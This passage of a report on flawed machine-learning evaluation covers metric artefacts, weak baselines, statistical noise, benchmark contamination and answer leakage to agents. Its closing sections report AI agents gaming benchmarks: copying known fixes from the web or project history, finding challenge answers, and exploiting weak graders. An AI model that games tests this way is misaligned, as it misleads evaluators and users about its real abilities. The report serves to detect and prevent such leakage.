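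| Data set | Best published method, adjusted | Random scores, adjusted | Best published method, unadjusted | Random scores, unadjusted | Size of readings, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.216 | 0.781 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.109 | 0.353 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.239 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
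| SMD (servers) | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.080 | 0.494 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five data sets. Faults in the fifth were short, averaging 90 steps, so random flags often missed them. Without adjustment, random scores did badly, but most of the published methods did worse than a simple rule that used the size of the readings as the score. Only GDN beat that rule on as many as four data sets.

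Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the adjustment, which credits the whole fault only if the detector flags more than K% of it, and averaging the F1 over all values of K. They kept some adjustment because labels often mark a whole period as faulty when only parts of it look unusual. On the SWaT data, a trained network got an average F1 of 0.88, and randomly generated anomaly scores got 0.41.

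Researchers have since adopted several replacement metrics. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on 250 series. A single random attempt reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors on at most 11% of the series, so the replacements are much safer than the old rule. When Lyu counted the best of several random attempts, metrics based on precision and recall mostly still distinguished real detectors from random ones, but those based on the ROC curve did not.

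Reporting the score of a random detector beside the others would have exposed the problem early. Another option, which *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows from research on clustering, is to rescale every score as

(score − random score) / (perfect score − random score).

On the SWaT data, the best published method gets 0.76 on this scale without point adjustment and −1.1 with it.

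### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers simulate the flow of air or water by solving equations approximately on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method at solving fluid equations with machine learning. They checked whether each paper compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one. Sixty (79%) failed at least one check, two were doubtful and 14 passed both. When unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt.

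The first rule matters because a standard method can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a standard method takes 100 seconds on a fine grid with an error of 0.1%, while a network takes one second with an error of 5%. The network looks 100 times faster, but if the standard method can reach a 5% error in half a second on a coarse grid, the network is half as fast at the same accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. For the most cited paper, they replaced a standard method on a 64-by-64 grid with another on a 7-by-7 grid, which reduced the network's speed-up from 1,000-fold to 7-fold. In another paper, a claimed 1,000-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown.

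The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. A weak baseline also doesn't prove that a network is slower. But the 14 papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that larger reported speed-ups are less trustworthy.

Researchers also tend not to report comparisons that their methods lose. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks, a technique known to be slower than standard methods on such problems. Only seven of the papers mentioned its relative speed.

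### Under-measured language models

Researchers who train a language model further to improve it usually compare the result with the original model. This comparison is unfair if they run the original model badly.

The issue came up in 2025 with papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program adjusts its parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers. In most of them, the original model's reported score was well below the scores that its developer or other researchers had measured. They suspected several settings:

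- The prompt left out worked examples or instructions that help an untrained model.
- The grader accepted the final answer only in a particular format, such as inside a box.
- The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was far from the recommended value.
- The limit on output length cut the model off before it reached an answer.

Training can fix these problems without making the model better at mathematics. If the program rewards only boxed answers, the model learns to box its answers and its score rises.

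The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that even meaningless rewards can improve a model's score. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. They had measured the model at about 49% before this training, but three other research teams got 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8%. The table adds the reported gains to 49% and compares the results with 64.3%.

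| What the program rewarded | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 | 78% | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 74% | 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21 | 70% | 6 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 16 | 65% | 1 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, also puts the adjusted gain for the box at about zero.

One commenter on the post reasonably objected that the adjusted gains compare scores from before and after training that come from different test set-ups. If the better set-up would also have added 15 points to the trained models, the original gains would be correct. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should test both models the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. Their main point was that if better settings alone can raise the score, the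 gain doesn't show better reasoning. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which doesn't mean the claims were false.

Shao and colleagues still give the gains as 21.4 and 29.1 in the conference version. They attribute the gains to behaviour the model had already learned, and never argued that random rewards teach mathematics. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt, with no training, improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, which supports the view that settings matter.

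Another of the seven papers trained a smaller Qwen model on a single example. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Before training, the model scored 51.7% in a separate test, which would cut the gain from 38 points to a still large 22. A mismeasured baseline therefore doesn't always account for most of a reported gain.

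That separate test comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran original and trained models with the same software and hardware, choosing the best settings for each, which avoids the commenter's objection. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. These are some of their average scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
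|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the original | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2, trained from it | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the original | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero 7B, trained from it | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gains and Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500, though Qwen's own version scored even higher on that test. Reinforcement learning therefore improved some models, but the result depended heavily on the starting model.

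### Chance error on small tests

On a 30-problem test, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on small tests typically varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points on AIME 2024 comes from ten runs of each model, with standard deviations of 7.7 and 4.8 points. The standard error of the difference is √((7.7² + 4.8²) / 10), or 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors.

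Averaging more runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems. A model that would solve 30% of all such problems could score several points higher or lower on another year's set, even if its developers averaged a thousand runs on each set.

### Intervals from cross-validation

Suppose the five folds of a cross-validation give AUCs of 0.78, 0.84, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.82. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.032. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × 0.032/√5, which gives 0.79 to 0.85.

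Dividing the standard deviation of five cross-validation scores by √5 gives the right standard error only if the scores are independent, and they aren't. Each model trains on four-fifths of the cases, so any two models share three-quarters of their training cases. Every case used to test one model is also used to train the other four. If the sample is unusual, all five scores are affected, and the differences between them don't show it.

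Roth measured how often such intervals fail. For each of about 1,800 data sets, Roth held back half the rows, cross-validated on the other half and checked whether the interval contained the AUC on the held-back rows. Nominal 95% intervals contained it only 55% of the time. In a second experiment, Roth repeated each cross-validation three times and compared other ways of calculating the interval.

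| Method | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Larger multiplier, to allow for having few folds | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Correction for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Repeating the cross-validation on resampled data | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Usual interval without dividing by √5 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Duplicate rows are a more likely cause of the 22.4% than the instability of decision trees, which is Roth's explanation. The resampling method draws rows at random with replacement, so copies of a row can end up in both the training and test folds.

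The 55% figure makes the usual interval look worse than it is, because the held-back rows are also a sample and their AUC has about as much chance error as the cross-validation average. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would have contained the held-back value only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the last method in the table, which gives 0.76 to 0.88 in the example above, is wide enough. The usual interval is still too narrow. In simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, where the true value was known, such intervals can miss it two to three times as often as they should.

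### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 820. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their 2.0-point difference is 1.75 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

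| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 790 | 10 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 |

The models differ on 40 questions, and B wins 30 of them. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tries. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The standard error of the difference is now 0.63 points, about a third of what it was.

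The totals alone aren't enough to run the test. If A had won 110 questions and B 130, the scores would still be 80% and 82%, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Developers therefore need to publish each model's result on every question, as Chandak and colleagues also recommend.

Lyu used the test to compare the ROC and precision-recall versions of one of the replacement metrics for anomaly detection. On 131 of the 250 series, the best of 41 random attempts came close to the best real detector under the ROC version but not under the precision-recall version, and the reverse happened on no series.

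The coin-flip calculation is valid only if the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same document, or ten scans come from one patient, the developer should compare the models document by document or patient by patient. Cross-validation folds share training data, so a paired test on fold scores produces too many false positives.

A paired test also can't detect a badly run baseline. A rise from 49% to 70% on 500 problems is far too large to be luck, but much of it could still come from the answer format.

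## Testing whether a language model has seen the questions

Developers of conventional models can set test cases aside before training. But a language model learns from text from across the public internet, which may include the questions and answers of tests that people later run on it. This contamination can raise a score, just as duplicates shared between the training and test sets do.

### How questions get into training data

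Sometimes the training data contain direct copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. One training set contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

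Training data can also contain a test problem in different words. One exercise in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data contained a function that does this with different code and variable names. Forum posts and articles that discuss a benchmark may quote a question and work through the answer.

When a software benchmark is built from real bug fixes, its answers are already in the published software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 such tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that almost half the tasks came from the web framework Django and that half of all tasks dated from 2020 or earlier. Later versions of Django normally include those fixes, the release notes may describe them, and public training sets collect bug reports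 and fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects.

Many benchmarks come split into training and test sets, but a web crawler will collect both. Withholding the answers doesn't help if someone else posts them or a later software release contains them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and published an audit explaining why. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

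The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had different problems. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit left 362 tasks unreviewed. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, based partly on a review of 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the organisation's own results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

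OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal details that the other model had not been given. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced the reference fix or the wording of the description for at least some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many.

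The published examples vary in strength. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned details of the description and the exact fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint about a missing username and produced the correct new condition, which also covered a missing password. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so an agent taking the test would see them anyway. This example shows that Claude could reproduce the project's old code, but doesn't show that it could reproduce the fix.

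### How flawed tests reward memory

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned this from the release notes without seeing the benchmark.

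A flawed test normally lowers scores, but it lowers them less for a model that has memorized the detail missing from the task. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 376 of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no flaw. One solves none of the 82 flawed tasks and scores 75.2%. The other solves 31 of them because it has memorized what their tests require, and it scores 81.4%. The 6.2-point difference is about as large as the rise in the best score over the six months before the audit. This similarity doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, since OpenAI did not publish how earlier models did on the same 31 tasks.

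The effect grows as models improve, because the flawed tasks make up a larger share of the remaining possible improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported a score of 93.9%. To reach that score, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solved all the others.

Success on nearly impossible tasks is useful evidence because it directly affects the model's score, rather than showing only what the model can recite. But it doesn't show where the model got the information. A capable model might guess a function's name from the project's conventions, and some of the 82 tasks were very hard rather than impossible. The method also works only on benchmarks with faulty tasks.

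### Searching for matching text

The standard precaution is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test and remove it. OpenAI's GPT-3 team, for example, looked for shared sequences of 13 words. This method requires access to the training data and misses paraphrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many duplicates published filters miss. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and found the closest matches to each test question. They counted a match as a duplicate if a language model judged that solving it would be enough to solve the test question. All of the MBPP problems and 76% of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one duplicate. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together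 removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The definition is broad, and in a manual check the language model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. With 100 pairs per problem, that error rate alone could produce a false duplicate for almost every problem, so the result depends on a second model that rechecked the accepted pairs. The result is still believable for MBPP because programmers often flatten lists, but for the same reason it is debatable whether such a match is contamination or ordinary practice.

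An evaluator without access to the training data can compare a model's answers with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original program (a token is a word or part of one). The share was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but never reached 50% for eight other models. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which asks agents to reorganise existing code, found little overlap with the reference solutions.

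Anthropic used a similar check to test whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench. A Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, ignoring overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed a problem from every model's score if any model's solution looked memorised. With a cut-off probability of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the card's results, Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

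High overlap is good evidence of copying, but a model may still have used something it memorized when overlap is low. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the solution itself, and comparing long sequences will not detect this.

### Marker strings and recall

Some benchmark creators put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in every file. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the creators of BIG-bench introduced the idea in 2022 so that developers could find and remove any document containing the string from training data. This method works only if developers filter for the string and nobody copies the questions without it.

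The string also serves as a test. A model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on a page that contained it, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce BIG-bench's. But the string was also meant to appear in discussions of the benchmark, so the page may not have included any questions. Failure to reproduce the string is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

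A more direct test is to ask the model for the questions or answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had experts reveal SWE-bench Verified task descriptions to models piece by piece and check whether the replies contained correct details not yet revealed. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

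The 18% is the stronger evidence, because the 65% includes tasks for which a model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django could often do that. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but also up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark.

### Disguised and newly written questions

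Another approach is to change the questions and see whether the score falls. Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
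| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result isn't comparable with the others because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2.0. The original scores had therefore depended more on what the models had learned about the projects than on recall of the questions. Having learned about Django is a legitimate advantage for a tool that programmers will use on Django, but the lower score after renaming is the better guide for a company with private code.

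The disguise may also have made the tasks harder, since `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries less clearly than `QuerySet` does. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

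The best-known experiment with newly written questions is GSM1k. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, without help from a language model. The revised version of the study used 1,205 new problems and found accuracy up to 8 points lower on them than on the old ones. The first version used 1,250 and reported falls of up to 13 points. Several models from the Mistral and Phi families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

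A fall could also mean that the new problems were harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new ImageNet images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick out the one new problem among five. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the falls.

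Contamination explained only part of these falls in score. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions and showed almost no fall, while one of the models with the largest falls gave the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected similar problems for training, or had chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, a form of selection on the test set that does not require the model to have seen any of the questions.

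New questions stay new only while they are private. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish theirs by the end of 2025 at the latest.

### How reliable statistical detectors are

Researchers have also developed statistical tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of these tests on 25 models. Of 335 checks, 201 (60%) were correct, while flipping a coin would get about half right.

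Part of the study used models with known training data, so the researchers could check both text that each model had trained on and similar text that it had not. They made 32 such checks with each method.

| Method | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect text with real text the model has not seen | 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect text with artificial text in the same style | 12 |
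| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model another example from the same data set makes it less confident | 16 |

CoDeC flagged everything as seen, so it was right half the time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference can't produce convincing artificial examples without more text than a typical benchmark contains. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the researchers had unseen text of the same kind. On real benchmarks, it sometimes gave false positives because the two sets of questions differed in style. An outside auditor rarely has suitable unseen questions, and if they exist, it may be simpler to test the model on them.

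Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that no single method covers every type of contamination, and that a benchmark free of it today may be in the next model's training data.

### How much exposure adds

None of these signs of exposure shows how much it raised the model's score, because a model that can recite a question might have answered it correctly without having seen it.

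In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure by controlling which answers models saw in training. Singh used 2,048 new four-option programming tasks. Nothing in a task showed which option was right, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task was therefore scored both with and without exposure, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

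Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Most of the gain usually remained when Singh reworded the tasks. These gains are small, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training and unexposed scores were only about 25%. However, Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength, so the results show that exposure can raise scores but don't measure how much it has raised them on real benchmarks.

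Spiesberger and colleagues tried to measure the effect under more realistic conditions. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo's training data were reworded versions of test questions. They then trained models on text containing the same share of reworded questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions left out of the training text. Training more heavily on half the questions raised scores by about 20 points on both halves but did not help on a similar benchmark.

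The models had therefore learned how to do this kind of question instead of memorising answers, and removing the exact test questions from the training data would not prevent that. But the 10 to 11 points may not apply to MuSR scores in general, because the team found no MuSR-like problems in the Olmo text they searched, and the rate came from other benchmarks.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

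To test a forecasting system properly, researchers have to ask about future events and wait. Many get faster results by running a backtest, in which the system answers as if it were an earlier date and predicts events whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcomes can leak.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", which someone asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is known in 2025, it must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another allowed this kind of reasoning. Researchers can prevent it by using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test, whatever the outcome.

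Search tools also leak later information, because web pages change without getting a new date and search engines rank old pages using newer data. A Google search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works, though few people connected that date with US elections until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A fixed archive of dated news articles is safer, but the program that searches it must also be old or very simple, so that later events don't affect its rankings.

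A language model's training data may cover events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They recommend testing only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

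Even partial knowledge of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, the score drops to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that certainty would bring.

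A common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models should have seen the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, which the usual check would count as leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the situation just after its cutoff than about the situation a year later. Leakage can also go unnoticed if the later questions are easier.

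Zhang and Stadie recommend two better comparisons. If the cutoff is known, an evaluator can look for a sudden change in scores at that date, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The evaluator can also give the same questions to a similar model with an earlier cutoff, which cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's average Brier score is 0.06 better on the older questions than on the newer ones, and the comparison model's is 0.02 better. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.04. This estimate assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate, and a comparison model too weak to show any fading will make the leakage look larger than it is.

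## Keeping answers out of an agent's reach during a test

A language model that only answers questions can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. An agent can also run commands, read files and often search the web. If the answer is somewhere it can reach, the agent may find it during the test, and a pass then measures retrieval instead of problem-solving.

Contamination happens during training, before the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an answer can leak during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model. These leaks are easier to deal with than contamination because the transcript, the full record of the agent's steps, usually shows them, and the evaluator can close the leak and run the same model again.

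### Where answers leak

| Where the answer is | Why it is there | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The project's history | The copy of the code includes changes made after the bug report | Delete everything later than the task's starting point |
| The public web | Someone posted the fix, a walkthrough or the benchmark itself | Cut off the network, or allow only listed sites |
| A newer version of the software | Later releases contain the fix | Install the required versions before the test |
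| Leftover files | A settings file or log contains the solution | Search the test environment for the answer beforehand |
| The grader | The hidden tests or answer key are on the agent's machine | Grade on another machine after the agent has finished |

Leftover files can leak an answer even to an agent without internet access. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally included it.

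### Cursor's audit

The main evidence on how much such leaks add to scores comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and has its own model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit that Cursor published in June 2026. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, working on SWE-Bench Pro, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor saw each problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed.

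In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked the network, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark, where sealing the test changed the order of the models. These are four of the results, in percent:

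| Model | Standard test | Sealed test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Composer was second of these four on the standard test and last on the sealed one.

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks when the test was sealed, so any loss of useful documentation doesn't seem to make the tasks much harder for a model that rarely looks up the fix. The sealed scores may be slightly too high, because package sites can hold newer versions of the software being fixed.

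Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. Some of the leaks through project history came from old copies of the test environments. Retrieval attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but it reported a larger gap on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model than for Anthropic's. It also used the results to argue for tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench.

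A later check suggests that the problem doesn't necessarily get worse with each new model. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate exploitation in successful runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, which their employer Scale AI released, they confirmed it in 24% of the compared tasks for Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in their settings, including network access, so these figures don't show how much the models themselves had changed.

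Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited a leak on 12 of those 13. A model that stops using leaked answers can therefore look worse than its predecessor.

### Finding an answer and needing it

The 63% in Cursor's audit overstates the share of successes that were undeserved. If Opus 4.8 could have solved none of the tasks counted in that 63% without the fix, its sealed score would have been about 32%. It was 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of them without it.

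The gap between how often an agent finds the answers and how much its score rises can be even larger. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

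An evaluator can test whether a score depends on a leaked answer by planting a wrong one. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) ran each question three times: with no planted answer, with a document containing the right answer, and with the same document containing a wrong one. In their simplest set-up, three fairly small models succeeded 19 to 26 percentage points more often with the right answer than with the wrong one. The two documents differed only in the answer, so the models must have relied on it.

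The planted answers also hid a real difference between models. The larger of two Qwen models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller without them, but when the right answers were available it scored 0.6 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

### CAISI's review of its own tests

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search of its past transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong.

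The reviewers found few successful cases involving leaked answers:

- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, three runs of GPT-5 and one of o3 succeeded by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. These were 0.3% of the transcripts.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 succeeded twice after reading a newer version of the code (0.1%).

They also found agents exploiting weak graders in 0.2% of the SWE-bench transcripts and 4.8% of those from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. People confirmed every reported case, but the search could have missed others, so the figures are lower bounds. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

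Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 newer models with web search on 23 of the Cybench challenges and found far more suspected cheating than CAISI did. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% without the passes that showed signs of cheating. Kouremetis compares the 37.1% of passes that were suspect with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all transcripts. The comparable share here is 15.4%, about 50 times CAISI's.

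The 26.1% is probably too low a measure of what the models could do, since some that looked up an answer would have solved the challenge without it. The instructions for these runs also didn't forbid searching for solutions.

### When looking things up is legitimate

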